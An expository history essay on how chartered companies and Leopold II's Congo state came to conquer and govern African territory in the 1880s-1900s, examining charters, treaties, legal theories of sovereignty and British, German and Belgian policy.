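# Chartered companies and private conquest in Africa

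## Why governments let companies conquer and rule in the 1880s

Between the 1880s and 1942, private companies with European shareholders ruled large parts of Africa, and some took the land with their own soldiers. In January 1897 the Royal Niger Company, a British trading firm, sent its army to attack Nupe, a Muslim emirate on the Niger. The army set out from Lokoja, a river port in what is now central Nigeria. Flint (1960), in *Sir George Goldie and the Making of Nigeria*, puts its strength at 513 African soldiers, 30 European officers and 900 porters, against a Nupe army of between ten and thirty thousand, most of it cavalry. George Goldie, who ran the company, led the campaign himself. After two days of fighting, the company's guns set fire to Bida, the capital. In February a new emir signed a treaty that put Nupe "entirely under the power of the company, and under the British Flag".

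The Royal Niger Company was a chartered company, one given special rights by a government through a formal grant. Its rights included governing territory. Historians call a profit-making business with such powers a company-state. In his foreword to Paci's *Sovereign Corporations* (2026), Teodoro Tagliaferri describes the classic version as a joint-stock company, legally separate from its shareholders and run by a board in Europe. It held a legal monopoly of some trade or region and exercised sovereign powers normally reserved to a state, such as taxing, judging, making treaties and waging war. The African companies fit this description loosely. For instance, the British government refused to write a monopoly into Goldie's charter, so he had to get one by other means.

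The table lists the main cases, dated from the charter or grant to the end of rule. Two of them were not chartered companies. Leopold II of Belgium held the Congo as a personal possession, and the firms in the French Congo were concession companies, which had exclusive economic rights over a territory but few or no formal powers to govern it.

| Holder | Territory today | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Leopold II | Democratic Republic of the Congo | 1885–1908 |
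| German East Africa Company | mainland Tanzania | 1885–1891 |
| Royal Niger Company | parts of Nigeria along the Niger and Benue | 1886–1900 |
| Imperial British East Africa Company | Kenya and, briefly, Uganda | 1888–1895 |
| British South Africa Company | Zimbabwe and Zambia | 1889–1923/24 |
| Mozambique Company | central Mozambique | 1891–1942 |
| Niassa Company | northern Mozambique | 1891–1929 |
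| French Congo concession companies | Gabon, Republic of the Congo, Central African Republic | 1899–about 1930 |

### The East India companies

By the 1880s, the chartered company was almost three centuries old. England chartered its East India Company in 1600 and the Dutch followed in 1602, when European rulers had little ability to act across oceans. England had no permanent public debt until 1694. Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, argue that rulers who wanted a share of Asian trade therefore delegated their own powers to companies. The companies could raise armies and navies, try criminals, mint coins, collect taxes and make war on non-European states, all at their shareholders' expense.

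Chartered companies worked better for long-distance trade than the alternatives. A company with its own warships got protection more cheaply and reliably than merchants who had to buy it. Older partnerships had pooled money for one voyage at a time, but a company kept its capital after a voyage ended, so it could survive the loss of a cargo. The English company also let its employees buy shares and trade on their own account, which gave men months away from London some reason to look after its interests. Force was part of the business from the start. An early Dutch governor-general wrote that "trade without war or war without trade cannot be maintained".

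Conquest on land upset the balance between trade and government. The English East India Company came to rule a fifth of the world's population. The Dutch East India Company spent more on governing than it earned from trade for most of the eighteenth century, and was bankrupt by 1800. Successive British charters ended the English company's trading monopolies, and the Crown took India from it after the rising of 1857. By then European states had the money, navies and salaried officials to run empires themselves, and the era of companies ruling as states seemed to be over.

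The old explanation therefore does not simply apply to the 1880s, when Britain was capable of governing a stretch of the Niger but its ministers did not want to pay for it.

### Territory without a budget

Flint's account of the Niger decision, based on Foreign Office files, shows in unusual detail how the British government came to hand its work to a company. The pressure came from France. In 1881 the French published a treaty with Segou, on the upper Niger, that reserved privileges for French merchants. In 1883 Jules Ferry, the new premier, annexed several ports between the British colonies of the Gold Coast and Lagos, and the French sent a gunboat to try to persuade the chiefs of Bonny, in the Niger delta, to accept French protection. British officials expected France to impose tariffs wherever it took control and shut British traders out.

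Edward Hewett, the British consul in the delta, had already set out the choices in January 1882. Britain could found a Crown colony, which meant British territory with its own administration and taxes. It could declare a protectorate, controlling the area's foreign relations without annexing it and leaving African rulers to run internal affairs. Or it could hand the area to a "Chartered Company of British Merchants", which Hewett liked best because it would spare the government the expense and trouble. Lord Kimberley, the colonial secretary, rejected a colony because he thought the region was disease-ridden and expected wars with its peoples and heavy demands on the British taxpayer.

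In November 1883 Gladstone's Liberal Cabinet chose a protectorate, on condition that it cost imperial funds nothing. Flint calls this policy impossible. Hewett needed vice-consuls, at about £5,000 a year. The Foreign Office doubted that a consul could tax anyone in a protectorate, because it was not British soil. Chancellor of the Exchequer Hugh Childers refused to release any money until the traders agreed to be taxed for the running costs.

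Lord Granville, the foreign secretary, asked an old colleague, Lord Aberdare, to sound the traders out in secret about a tax. Aberdare, who chaired Goldie's firm, then called the National African Company, consulted Goldie and one other director, and they refused. Flint interprets the refusal as deliberate, since a Foreign Office with its own tax revenue on the Niger would have had little reason to let a company govern there. Officials instead saved £3,640 a year by closing three consulates and cutting back others, and the Treasury contributed £5,790 for outfits and presents to chiefs. To save another salary, the Foreign Office made the company's chief agent its vice-consul on the river, knowing that he would use the post to build a monopoly for his employers.

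Britain lost the Cameroons because the argument over money lasted six months. When Hewett sailed into the Cameroons River on 19 July 1884 to sign treaties, he found the German flag flying.

Germany had arrived late in Africa, so it had good reason to insist on effective occupation, the rule that a claim to territory needs some real authority on the spot. The powers adopted a version of the rule at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, but it covered only new possessions on the coast, almost all of which already had a European claimant. Flint thinks it had no practical effect. But Foreign Office officials had worried that Germany would point to the absence of any British administration on the Niger, so three days before the conference opened, a Cabinet committee let Goldie's company hoist the Union Jack at places where it held its own title. The conference also left Britain with a duty to keep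 the river open to all nations and protect foreign merchants on it, and Britain needed someone to carry this out.

In January 1885 Villiers Lister, an under-secretary at the Foreign Office, put the case for a charter to the Cabinet. He argued that direct rule would require "a colonial government and a river fleet", while the company was "perfectly able and willing" to do the job instead. But Childers saw no need for a charter. Lord Selborne, the lord chancellor, suspected that the company had obtained its treaties with African rulers by fraud, and Lord Northbrook at the Admiralty suspected a plot to create a monopoly. The Cabinet agreed only to a charter with close government control, and Lord Salisbury's Conservatives kept that condition when they took office in June.

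Ministers dropped the condition largely because of politics in Parliament. R. S. Wright, the Treasury's expert on charters, advised that the control they wanted would need an Act of Parliament. The Liverpool merchants, who were Goldie's rivals, and their friends in the Commons would have opposed it, and the debate might have brought down the minority government. Wright instead recommended a vague charter that needed no vote. Gladstone was back in power when the company accepted it in March 1886, so both parties had a hand in the result.

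Salisbury's second government bypassed the Commons again three years later. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Sir John Swinburne asked on 24 August 1889 for a delay in chartering the British South Africa Company, because the grant conferred "rights almost of sovereignty" and members had not discussed it. A minister replied two days later that the government had decided to grant the charter, although its terms were still unsettled. Hansard also records one member's prediction that the company would drag Britain into a war costing "half-a-dozen millions". Others saw the distance from Westminster as an advantage. After the battle of Bida, The Spectator praised the heroism that Englishmen showed "when once released from their dependence on the House of Commons".

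### What the investors expected

Goldie's company was hardly rich enough to be a government. When it formed in 1882 it had a nominal capital of £1,000,000, but it raised only £66,675 in new money. Its shareholders would carry the cost of ruling the Niger if ruling let them keep competitors out. Goldie regarded the tightly controlled charter that ministers first proposed as worse than none, because it would have loaded the company with expenses and given it nothing in return. At one point he threatened to hand the company's treaties to France. (The Foreign Office decided, correctly in Flint's view, that he was bluffing.)

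The final terms allowed the company, with the foreign secretary's consent, to levy duties that would repay what it had spent acquiring its treaties. Investors advanced the money for this sort of empire, but they meant to recover a good part of it from the river's trade.

### Bismarck's version

Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, explained his case for chartered companies to the Reichstag, the German parliament, on 26 June 1884, in a speech now available in English as *Bismarck on “Pragmatic” Colonization*. He rejected what he called the French system, in which a state picks a strip of land, sends officials and garrisons, and then tries to attract settlers. Germany would instead issue charters on the English model, and he cited the East India Company as an encouraging example. The merchants would govern, and the Empire would supply a consul to hear complaints, courts for Europeans,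 and as much protection as it could manage without garrisons. The Spectator reported that week that he also cited the small size of the German fleet.

Bismarck had a reason beyond saving money for leaving colonization to merchants. He said the French system required the government to judge beforehand which ventures would succeed, whereas his would let merchants choose and bear most of the loss if a venture failed. But in the same passage he promised that the Empire would stand by any colony that took root and then asked for its protection. The weakness of this plan was that merchants whom the government did not control could commit it to unlimited obligations.

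GHDI's document collection *Military International Relations and Colonialism* dates the imperial patent for Carl Peters's Society for German Colonization to 27 February 1885. The German East Africa Company grew out of this society. Less than four years later, Bismarck's son Herbert told the Reichstag that the company had failed and that the Empire must step in, according to *German Colonial Policy*, a telegraphed news report of January 1889.

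British officials were watching Bismarck's policy, an idea he had taken from English charters. Lister attached a note on the policy to his memorandum and argued that Britain would do best to copy it, since Germany was the most likely source of trouble.

### Cheap empire and its rivals

Galbraith (1970), in *Rhodesian History*, states the cost explanation most plainly. British governments wanted more in Africa than Parliament would pay for, so they used chartered companies to get it. He adds that the cheapest policy can end up costing the most. Earlier attempts to save money in southern Africa had helped cause a series of frontier wars, and the war of 1850–53 cost the imperial government hundreds of thousands of pounds.

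*Sovereignty Ltd* (Riaz 2019) compares two other accounts by historians. Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher see strategy as the main motive. They argue that British policymakers preferred informal influence and annexed land only where it failed. In their view, tropical Africa mattered little to British trade, and the scramble for it followed from crises elsewhere, above all the British occupation of Egypt in 1882. P. J. Cain and A. G. Hopkins instead emphasise the role of "gentlemanly capitalists", the financial and service interests centred on the City of London. Riaz finds both accounts too general and argues that one firm's commercial interests drove British expansion on the Niger.

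Egypt did affect the Niger question, but indirectly. In June 1884 Herbert Bismarck warned London that Germany would oppose Britain over Egypt's finances unless it gave way on colonies, and Ferry hoped to use international commissions to constrain Britain both in Egypt and on the Niger. This helps explain why Britain was so vulnerable at the Berlin Conference. It explains much less about the Cabinet's decision of November 1883, which resulted from two years of alarm about French tariffs and the palm-oil trade.

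Goldie's share register shows little City investment. Charles Mills, a partner in the company's bank, put in £1,500, and the politician Joseph Chamberlain put in £950. The British South Africa Company fits Cain and Hopkins's argument better, since Baron Nathan Rothschild was, according to Galbraith, among the backers of one of the two syndicates that merged to form it.

Flint's evidence that Goldie kept the Foreign Office short of money for his own ends is direct and, on the whole, convincing. But Goldie did not create the shortage. Before Granville wrote to Aberdare, Kimberley had already turned down a colony and the Cabinet had forbidden any charge on imperial funds. The Oil Rivers, the stretch of delta coast beside the Niger's mouths, had the same consul, the same French threat and the same Treasury reluctance to spend. Hewett had wanted a chartered company there too, but the area had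 forty-five competing firms, which he hoped would amalgamate. No company ever governed the Oil Rivers, and British officials ended up running them as the Niger Coast Protectorate. On the Niger, by contrast, Goldie had bought out his last French competitor a fortnight before the Berlin Conference met, and when ministers looked for a company to take responsibility for the river, there was only one firm to ask.

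## Where a company's legal power to rule came from

Goldie's company relied on treaties and a charter for the right to tax and judge the people who lived along the Niger, because its hold on the river's trade gave it no such right. African rulers signed powers over to the company in the treaties, and the charter, granted by a European monarch, authorised the company to use them.

Zollmann (2023), in *»Kaufmännische« und andere Souveränitäten in Afrika*, describes how trading companies settled on the West African coast in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Europeans accepted that a private company could acquire sovereign rights there if the local ruler and the company's own government both consented. The treaties usually gave the company a small district around a fort in return for regular payments, and the two sides signed as equals. The companies had too few soldiers, and lost too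 many of them to disease, to consider ruling the interior. In the 1880s their successors used the same kind of treaty to claim whole countries.

### Kingdoms for sale in Borneo

In *Rogue Empires*, Press traces the idea of buying an empire in Africa to Borneo. James Brooke, an English veteran of the East India Company, became rajah of Sarawak in 1841 by agreement with the Sultan of Brunei and ruled it as his own kingdom, without a charter. In the Toynbee Prize Foundation's *How to Start an Empire* (2017), Press describes several Americans, among them James Torrey, who hoped to do the same in Sabah, in the north of the island.

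The Americans failed, but a British merchant, Alfred Dent, and an Austrian consul, Baron von Overbeck, took over their claim and obtained new grants from the sultans of Brunei and Sulu. In 1881 Gladstone's government gave Dent's British North Borneo Company a royal charter. Spain protested, and Granville replied that Britain was neither claiming sovereignty in Borneo nor granting any powers of government there. The Crown had only made the company a legal body and recognised the powers the sultans had given it.

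This doctrine let Britain back a company's rule over a country without taking responsibility for the country. Goldie set up his own firm a year later. The *Royal Charter granted to the National African Company* repeats the firm's stated aims, which included acquiring charters, monopolies and powers from the British government, any other government or "any potentate" in Africa.

Press argues that speculators in Africa had found a loophole in international law that let them buy the right to rule from a local sovereign and present it to Europe as legal title. At the Berlin Conference, Bismarck and Leopold II treated these private realms as precedents, and Leopold won recognition for a Congo state of his own.

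A later article, *Buying Sovereignty* (Press, 2022), describes the result as a marketplace in which colonial sovereignty could change hands in all the ways that European law allowed for property, including leases, options and collateral pledges. In 1892 the German New Guinea Company sold some of its sovereign rights and bought them back soon afterwards. Leopold told one of his lawyers to make offers to struggling chartered companies that might want to sell their powers of government. Europeans did not treat their own countries this way. When Denmark suggested swapping its Caribbean islands for North Schleswig, Kaiser Wilhelm II refused, writing, "My subjects are not for sale for a few islands!"

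Press's German evidence is strong, but the market in sovereignty was unusual because a company could rarely sell without its home government's permission, and that government was also the most likely buyer. British government lawyers later advised that once Orders in Council had placed a territory under the Crown's jurisdiction, no subject could remove it from that jurisdiction. Zollmann also disputes Press's view that neither the German Empire nor its businessmen consistently wanted colonial control. He agrees that they preferred to buy sovereignty, but points out that Germany was already using force to establish it under Bismarck.

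### The Niger charter of 1886

Queen Victoria's charter to Goldie's company, dated 10 July 1886, begins with the company's claim that the kings, chiefs and peoples of the Niger basin had "ceded the whole of their respective territories to the Company". The company said it had promised in return not to interfere with their laws and to pay an agreed price for any private property it took. A schedule at the end of the charter lists the treaties, which the company made in 1884.

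Clause 1 authorised the company to "hold and retain the full benefit" of these cessions, including any powers of government, public order and defence that came with them. As in Borneo, the Crown was confirming powers that someone else had granted. If a ruler had not actually ceded his powers, clause 1 did not give them to the company. Under clause 2 the company had to keep its treaty promises, unless it made a new agreement that the foreign secretary approved. Clause 12 let it acquire more territory by "purchase, cession, or other lawful means", also with his approval.

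Britain also made sure that the company stayed British. Its directors had to be British subjects (clause 3). It could not transfer its treaty rights without the foreign secretary's consent (clause 4), so Goldie could no longer threaten to hand them to France. The company had to follow the foreign secretary's suggestions if he objected to its dealings with a foreign power (clause 5), and it had to give way in any part of its territory where he thought someone else had a claim (clause 13).

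Clauses 6 to 9 covered the treatment of Africans. The company was to discourage domestic slavery and abolish it "by degrees", as far as practicable. It could not interfere with religion except "in the interests of humanity". Its courts had to pay careful regard to local law, especially on land, inheritance and marriage. The foreign secretary could object to anything the company did in these matters and tell it what to do instead, but no clause gave the inhabitants a way to complain to him.

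Clause 14 allowed the company to use customs duties only to pay for government and to recover its treaty costs. The foreign secretary could demand accounts and change the rates. The clause also denied the company the right to set up a monopoly and promised foreign merchants equal access to markets.

These promises were weaker than they looked. All traders were subject to "administrative dispositions in the interests of commerce and of order", which the company would draft. Any duty the company charged itself also went towards its own costs of government, whereas a new competitor lost the money.

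Clauses 15 and 16 passed Britain's obligations under the Berlin agreement on to the company and made it pay for any courts and officers that the foreign secretary required. British officials, including naval and military officers, had to assist the company, and courts had to interpret any uncertainty in the charter to the company's "best advantage". The Crown could revoke the charter whenever that seemed "expedient", without having to prove misconduct, and the charter promised no compensation.

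### Five grants compared

Other companies received their powers on quite different terms. The table sets the Niger charter beside four other grants.

| Grant | Source of the power to rule | Main powers | Main limits | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Schutzbrief, 1885 | treaties with East African rulers, confirmed by the emperor | all rights in the treaties; courts for Africans and Europeans | German management; government supervision | no fixed term; the emperor could amend it |
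| Niger charter, 1886 | treaties with Niger rulers, confirmed by the Queen | government, courts, customs duties | no monopoly; foreign secretary could object | until the Crown chose to revoke it |
| Zanzibar grant to the British East Africa company, 1887 | the Sultan of Zanzibar | government, courts and taxes in the sultan's name | the sultan kept his sovereignty and his existing customs income | 50 years |
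| South Africa charter, 1889 | the Queen, and any African grants her minister approved | police, ordinances, land grants, mining | no trade monopoly, with exceptions | review after 25 years; revocation for serious failure |
| Mozambique Company decrees, 1891 | the Portuguese crown | government, taxes, exclusive economic rights | Portuguese company; state share of profits | 25 years, later 50 |

The German document was the shortest. It was a Schutzbrief, or letter of protection, the German emperor's equivalent of a charter. The operative clause in German History in Documents and Images' *Kaiserlicher Schutzbrief für Carl Peters' Gesellschaft für deutsche Kolonisation* lets Peters's society exercise every right arising from the treaties it had submitted, so its power depended on what Peters had written into them. Zollmann quotes the terms of one he signed in December 1884 with the Sultan of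 Usagara, in what is now Tanzania. In exchange for presents and protection, the sultan ceded everything that made up state supremacy under "the concept of German constitutional law". The treaty listed mines, rivers, forests, tolls, taxes, courts, administration and an armed force. Peters evidently chose these words for readers in Berlin.

European governments already recognised the sultan of Zanzibar as a sovereign, so the British company could run part of his coast under his flag without claiming it from him. It received its British charter the following year. Portugal regarded central Mozambique as Portuguese already and could hand it to a company by decree, whether or not any African ruler had agreed. According to Zollmann, Portugal was still citing papal bulls of 1442 and 1472 in 1883 to defend its claims in the lands between Angola and Mozambique.

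### When the treaty did not cover it

The British South Africa Company relied on its charter for the power to govern because its African documents did not grant it. Cecil Rhodes, a diamond magnate and politician in the Cape Colony, created the company. Its main asset was the Rudd concession, in which Lobengula, king of the Ndebele, had granted a monopoly of metals and minerals, according to South African History Online. The concession covered only mining.

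The charter, which Paci prints in full, allowed for this difficulty. The company could keep the benefit of its concessions "so far as they are valid". It could acquire powers of government through later agreements, but could use them only after sending the secretary of state a copy of the agreement and getting his approval. Article 10 was less carefully drawn, because it gave the company powers that did not rest on any African grant. It required the company to preserve order "in such ways and manners as it shall consider necessary", and let it raise police and make laws with the minister's approval.

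An Order in Council of May 1891 then declared that the Queen had jurisdiction in the region "by treaty, grant, usage, sufferance, and other lawful means", and let the High Commissioner, Britain's senior representative in South Africa, make law there by proclamation. Another order in 1898 gave the company the general administration of Southern Rhodesia, today's Zimbabwe. By then the company's right to govern came from London and hardly depended on what Lobengula had or had not ceded.

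Rhodes's investors also got better terms than Goldie's. The company could grant concessions for banks, railways, docks, telegraphs and waterworks without breaking the ban on monopoly. Its charter was harder to revoke, too. Under the text published in The London Gazette in December 1889, the Crown could do so only if the company had "substantially failed" to observe the charter or was not using its powers to advance the interests it had promised to serve. Otherwise the government could not rewrite the administrative clauses for 25 years, though it kept the right to annex the territory.

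Holding both kinds of title let companies choose the more useful one. They could present treaties to their home governments as private property, which the state would have to respect or buy. The New Guinea Company did this with some success. German officials distinguished its *Landeshoheit*, the right to govern the territory, from the Empire's *Oberhoheit*, an undefined overriding supremacy. In 1898 Germany paid the company for its share of sovereignty. When dealing with Africans and rival merchants, a company could instead point to its charter and flag, and to the navy that might defend them.

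In 1918 the Privy Council in London, the highest court for the colonies, rejected the British South Africa Company's claim to own the unallotted land in Southern Rhodesia.

### Could a company be sovereign?

Lawyers at the time disagreed about whether a private body could hold sovereign rights. Travers Twiss, a British jurist who advised Leopold II, was one of the boldest defenders of the idea. Press calls him "eminent (if increasingly mercenary)". Twiss cited the Teutonic Knights and the Knights of Malta, religious orders that had governed territory of their own. Some later writers went further and held that a private body became a state the moment it acquired sovereign rights, even if no government recognised it.

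Ferdinand Lentner, who published a treatise on international colonial law in Vienna in 1886, took nearly the opposite view. In a passage that Zollmann quotes, he argued that a company's privileges and monopolies were only private rights attached to land, and that the company had not acquired any sovereignty by itself.

What African rulers could cede was an even more awkward question. Franz von Holtzendorff, a leading German authority, wrote in 1887 that the chiefs of "barbarous" peoples lacked the elementary concepts of political life. But he also classed cession as an act that depended on the will of more than one state, and he accepted that Europeans gave even stateless peoples a kind of legal personality by making agreements with them. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a chief who could not hold sovereignty could not have ceded it to Carl Peters.

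John Westlake, professor of international law at Cambridge, argued in the 1890s that people whom Europeans considered uncivilised could transfer property, because they understood it, but not sovereignty, because they had no conception of it. He counted people as civilised if they could provide a government under which Europeans could live much as they did at home.

This reasoning was contemptuous of Africans, but it also weakened the companies' claim to rule. If African rulers had no sovereignty to sell, the companies had bought none, and only a European state could create it. German law also shifted sovereignty to the state. In his Reichstag speech of 1884, Bismarck had spoken of a "merchant sovereignty" held like a fief from the Empire. Less than two years later, a statute declared that the emperor exercised the power of protection in Germany's overseas territories. Jurists came to equate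 that power with full state authority and to treat the land as ownerless before the Germans arrived, so the treaties placed no obligations on Germany.

Some Africans continued to hold the Germans to their treaties. Leaders of the Duala in Cameroon invoked their treaty of 1884 when the colonial government moved to expropriate their land in 1910. The dispute ended in 1914, when the Germans executed Rudolf Manga Bell for alleged treason.

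The treaties were often poor evidence of what the parties had agreed. In the Toynbee Prize Foundation interview, Press says that European archives contain many differently worded versions of what should have been one text. In Namibia he found that many of the treaties had disappeared.

### Supervision on paper

The two British charters gave ministers a great deal of control, but they had to take the initiative to use most of it. Many clauses begin with some version of "if at any time Our Secretary of State thinks fit", and he could object only to what he had heard about. The Niger charter did not require a British official to live in the territory and watch the company. Germany sent an imperial commissioner to South West Africa, now Namibia, where a private company also held governing rights. According to Zollmann, the commissioner had a staff of two German officials.

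The South Africa charter required more paperwork. Every year the company had to submit a budget for the next year and accounts that separated public revenue from commercial profit. The government could also insist on appointing a director. Yet Galbraith concludes in *Crown and Charter* (1974) that ministers were unwilling to use the controls they had, mainly because they recognised that taking responsibility might mean spending money and because they grew more timid in the face of Rhodes's aggressiveness. Colonial Office staff criticised Rhodes in private but did little about it, and most of his fellow directors were no more active. From 1890 he was also prime minister of the Cape, with a secure majority in its parliament.

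In December 1895 Rhodes's men invaded the Transvaal, a neighbouring Boer republic, in the Jameson Raid. The supplemental charter that followed in 1900 suggests which controls had been missing. It barred the company from keeping military police. It gave the secretary of state's agents access to all the company's documents, and required the directors to send him copies of their decisions on administration within eight days. He could now cancel those decisions and dismiss directors or staff who disobeyed him. Ministers were still cautious about money, and Article 8 stated that neither charter made the secretary of state or the Treasury liable for the company's finances.

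## Leopold II's privately owned Congo state

Leopold II of Belgium had nobody above him in the Congo, whereas Goldie and Rhodes had a minister in London who could object to what they did. By 1876 he had spent twenty years studying how colonies might enlarge a small country, but the Belgian parliament gave him neither money nor authority to found one. He worked through private associations instead, paid for treaties out of his own fortune, and persuaded the powers one by one to treat the last of these associations as a government.

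### Three associations

In September 1876 Leopold invited explorers, scientists and foreign representatives to a geographical conference in Brussels. They founded the International African Association to build research stations in central Africa and help suppress the slave trade. Leopold headed its international committee, and most European countries and the United States formed national committees. According to Swanepoel's *Britain and the Association Internationale du Congo, January 1884* (2025), the association met only once and achieved neither aim.

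In 1877 Henry Morton Stanley, a British-born journalist, followed the Congo to the Atlantic and showed that ships could use long stretches of it. Wiley (1989), in *Commerce, Race, and Diplomacy*, describes how Leopold hired Stanley and set up a second body with outside subscribers, the Committee for the Study of the Upper Congo. After Stanley sailed for Africa in 1879, Leopold secretly dissolved the committee and took sole charge of the expedition without telling him. In December 1881 Leopold was still urging Stanley to buy as much land as he could for the committee, while assuring him that Belgium wanted no territory in Africa.

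The third body, the International Association of the Congo, appeared around the end of 1882. Despite its name, it had no national committees, and Leopold controlled it alone.

By then Stanley had founded a chain of stations up the river, including Leopoldville, now Kinshasa. By the end of 1883 he had reached Stanley Falls, more than a thousand miles inland. At each stop he made treaties with the local chiefs, using what Wiley calls a combination of bribery and force. Leopold thought the early treaties were too weak, and in October 1882 he complained to his aide, Colonel Maximilien Strauch, that they needed at least an article in which the chiefs "delegate to us their sovereign rights".

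Even with that article, no government had to respect a private association's treaty. Leopold also lacked an outlet to the sea. On 26 February 1884 Britain, hoping to keep the French out, signed a treaty recognising Portugal's old claim to the mouth of the Congo in return for low tariffs. Leopold had spent the previous weeks getting Lord Granville, the foreign secretary, to soften the treaty for his benefit. As soon as it was signed, he joined the French, the Germans and British merchants in a successful campaign to destroy it.

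### Recognition in Washington

Leopold approached the United States first. His agent there was Henry Shelton Sanford, a businessman and former American minister in Brussels. Sanford moved to Washington in late 1883 and did much of his lobbying over dinner, so a hostile newspaper called him "the gastronomic diplomat".

Leopold wrote to President Chester Arthur asking the United States to recognise the flag of his Congo association. In return he offered to admit American goods free of duty and let American citizens acquire land. Frederick Frelinghuysen, the secretary of state, wanted foreign markets for surplus American manufactures, and Leopold's lobbyist, Henry Sanford, told him that 80 million people on the Congo were "thirsting for trade". The Senate's report later put the number at 50 million. John Tyler Morgan, the Alabama senator who chaired the foreign relations committee, also wanted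 customers. He was a white supremacist and hoped that black Americans would emigrate to the Congo.

Much of what Sanford told American politicians was untrue. He described the African association of 1876, with its national committees and royal patrons, although Leopold's Congo association was the body seeking recognition. Senator Morgan's committee asked for documents, and in March 1884 Sanford sent it a history that omitted the Congo association. He also presented Stanley as an American, although Stanley had never become a citizen. In December 1883 President Arthur assured Congress, in a passage Sanford had helped to draft, that the society "does not aim at permanent political control".

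The Senate voted for recognition on 10 April 1884. On 22 April Frelinghuysen and Sanford exchanged declarations that used the names of the two associations interchangeably. Leopold acknowledged in 1885 that the United States had been the first power to recognise his flag, according to US State Department correspondence.

The historian Martin Ewans thinks the confusion over names mattered less than Leopold's promise of free trade. That promise was also false. Swanepoel writes that while Sanford was making it, Leopold's agents were signing treaties with Congolese chiefs that gave the association monopolies.

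### France, Germany and Britain

France recognised the association on 23 April, the day after the Americans. In exchange, Leopold gave France first refusal on his territories if he ever had to sell them. French officials expected the association to run out of money and believed they had secured the Congo cheaply. They also feared that the Anglo-Portuguese treaty would shut them out. Leopold did not want to sell. In early December, during the Berlin Conference, the British ambassador in Paris heard that the association hoped the conference would help it get out of the agreement, and that Leopold was willing to cede the same territories to Germany.

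The agreement with France turned Leopold's weak finances into an advantage. If his association collapsed, France would take over the Congo and impose its tariffs, so Britain, Germany and Portugal now had a reason to keep the association going.

Bismarck did not believe Leopold's professed concern about the slave trade, and he demanded to know exactly what territory the association claimed. He was shocked to learn that it claimed much of central Africa, but he still recognised the association in early November 1884, just before the Berlin Conference opened. According to Wiley, he did so because he wanted free trade on the Congo and good relations with France, and thought it hardly mattered whether an eccentric king indulged his fancies in Africa. The British ambassador in Paris suspected that Bismarck expected the French to take over soon and would be glad to see them busy so far from Europe.

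The British knew more about the association than the Americans had. In January 1884 Lister, the Foreign Office official who later argued for Goldie's charter, wrote that its treaties seemed to convey "the idea of strict monopoly". In April Leopold's secretary told the British that the association would never become a commercial undertaking. Hansard records that on 5 May an MP asked whether its treaties excluded all other traders, and Lord Edmond Fitzmaurice, a Foreign Office minister, replied that they did. By July Lister was denouncing an association that "cheats the natives out of their lands and sovereign rights".

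Britain recognised Leopold's International Association of the Congo on 16 December 1884. Bismarck had pressed Britain to do so, and Edward Malet, the British ambassador in Berlin, warned that refusing could make Germany hostile on a matter of the highest importance to Britain. To justify the decision, Foreign Office lawyers had to explain how a private association could have a national flag. Julian Pauncefote, the under-secretary, first proposed calling the association an "inchoate state". He then argued that the chiefs' treaties had created several free states, and that Britain was only recognising the flag of the body that administered them.

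According to Swanepoel, Granville received a report in February 1885 that the association's agents had flogged Hausa labourers from the Gold Coast, who were British subjects, for running away from a station. One man died after 600 lashes. Two months later Granville allowed Leopold to recruit replacements in Sierra Leone.

### From association to state

The powers settled Leopold's territorial claims in the Congo through separate agreements made during the Berlin Conference, which did not formally give him the territory. France supported his claim to the river mouth and its north bank, and in return he gave up the Kouilou valley, farther north. Portugal wanted both banks, but Britain, France and Germany made it accept only the south bank and the enclave of Cabinda, because they did not want Portuguese customs officers controlling the entrance to the river.

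The association had no seat at the conference, but two men in the American delegation were working for Leopold. John Kasson, the American delegate, had brought Sanford as his associate and Stanley as his expert. Kasson was enthusiastic about American trade and believed that the United States would get all the benefits of owning the Congo without having to pay for its government.

Belgium recognised the Congo association on 23 February 1885, three days before the conference closed. The foreign minister's report, in the Chambre des Représentants' *Déclarations du 23 février 1885, relatives à la reconnaissance de l'Association internationale*, confused it with the African association, as the Americans had. The report credited the African association with the treaties, then described the recognition of the Congo association's flag. The Belgian parliament allowed Leopold to become head of the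 new state, which was named the Independent State of the Congo but is usually called the Congo Free State in English. An American diplomat thought Leopold announced the title separately to distinguish it from his Belgian crown.

Unlike a chartered company, Leopold's Congo had no charter that a government could revoke or rewrite. His association signed the Berlin agreement as a state, alongside the governments that had recognised it. It promised them free trade, but had no home government to make it keep the promise. The United States never ratified the agreement, though President Grover Cleveland recognised the new state in September 1885.

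Like Goldie, Leopold claimed to govern under treaties in which African rulers had given up their powers, and he used those powers to make money and exclude competitors. Both men also raised private armies and needed outside investors. But Goldie had shareholders and a board, while Leopold could change the law of the Congo by decree and own shares in the companies that profited from it.

### An army and a shortage of money

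Leopold's army, the Force Publique ("public force"), defended the state's borders and put down resistance inside them. Its officers between 1885 and 1908 included hundreds of Belgians and dozens of Scandinavians, according to a history of the force on doc.surf. At first most of the soldiers were mercenaries from Zanzibar and West Africa, particularly Hausa. The state soon began taking Congolese men through annual levies, until it hardly needed foreign soldiers.

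Between 1892 and 1894 the force fought the Swahili-Arab traders who dominated the eastern Congo and competed with the state for ivory. The military history site Weapons and Warfare puts the force at 6,000 men in 1892 and 10,000 by 1894, after the state hired some 4,200 mercenaries and absorbed militia into the regular army. Leopold won the war, but he did not have secure control of his own soldiers. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, reports that there were several mutinies and that some soldiers joined local chiefs in rebellion. Officers tolerated looting, rape and mutilation and considered such violence necessary to subdue the population.

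The army was expensive, and the Berlin agreement had made it harder to fund by forbidding import duties in the Congo basin. The state depended mostly on export duties, which brought in very little.

Leopold first tried to fund the Congo state by borrowing. In 1887 he paid off the foreigners who had contributed to the venture, most of them British, for £16,888, according to *The Founding of the Congo Independent State*. The Congo state issued its own bonds under a decree of February 1888. The same account dates this $30 million loan to 1887 and wrongly lists it among the money Leopold obtained from the Belgian government. Belgium did lend the Congo state 25 million francs, about $5 million, in 1890.

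A year before that loan, Leopold had made a will leaving the Congo to Belgium. The Chambre des Représentants' *Approbation du Traité de cession conclu, le 9 janvier 1895* quotes his letter telling the finance minister about the will. He promised to keep directing the work until he died, but said Belgium could form closer ties with "my possessions" sooner if it wished. Belgian politicians who voted for the loan could regard it as money spent on a territory their country would inherit.

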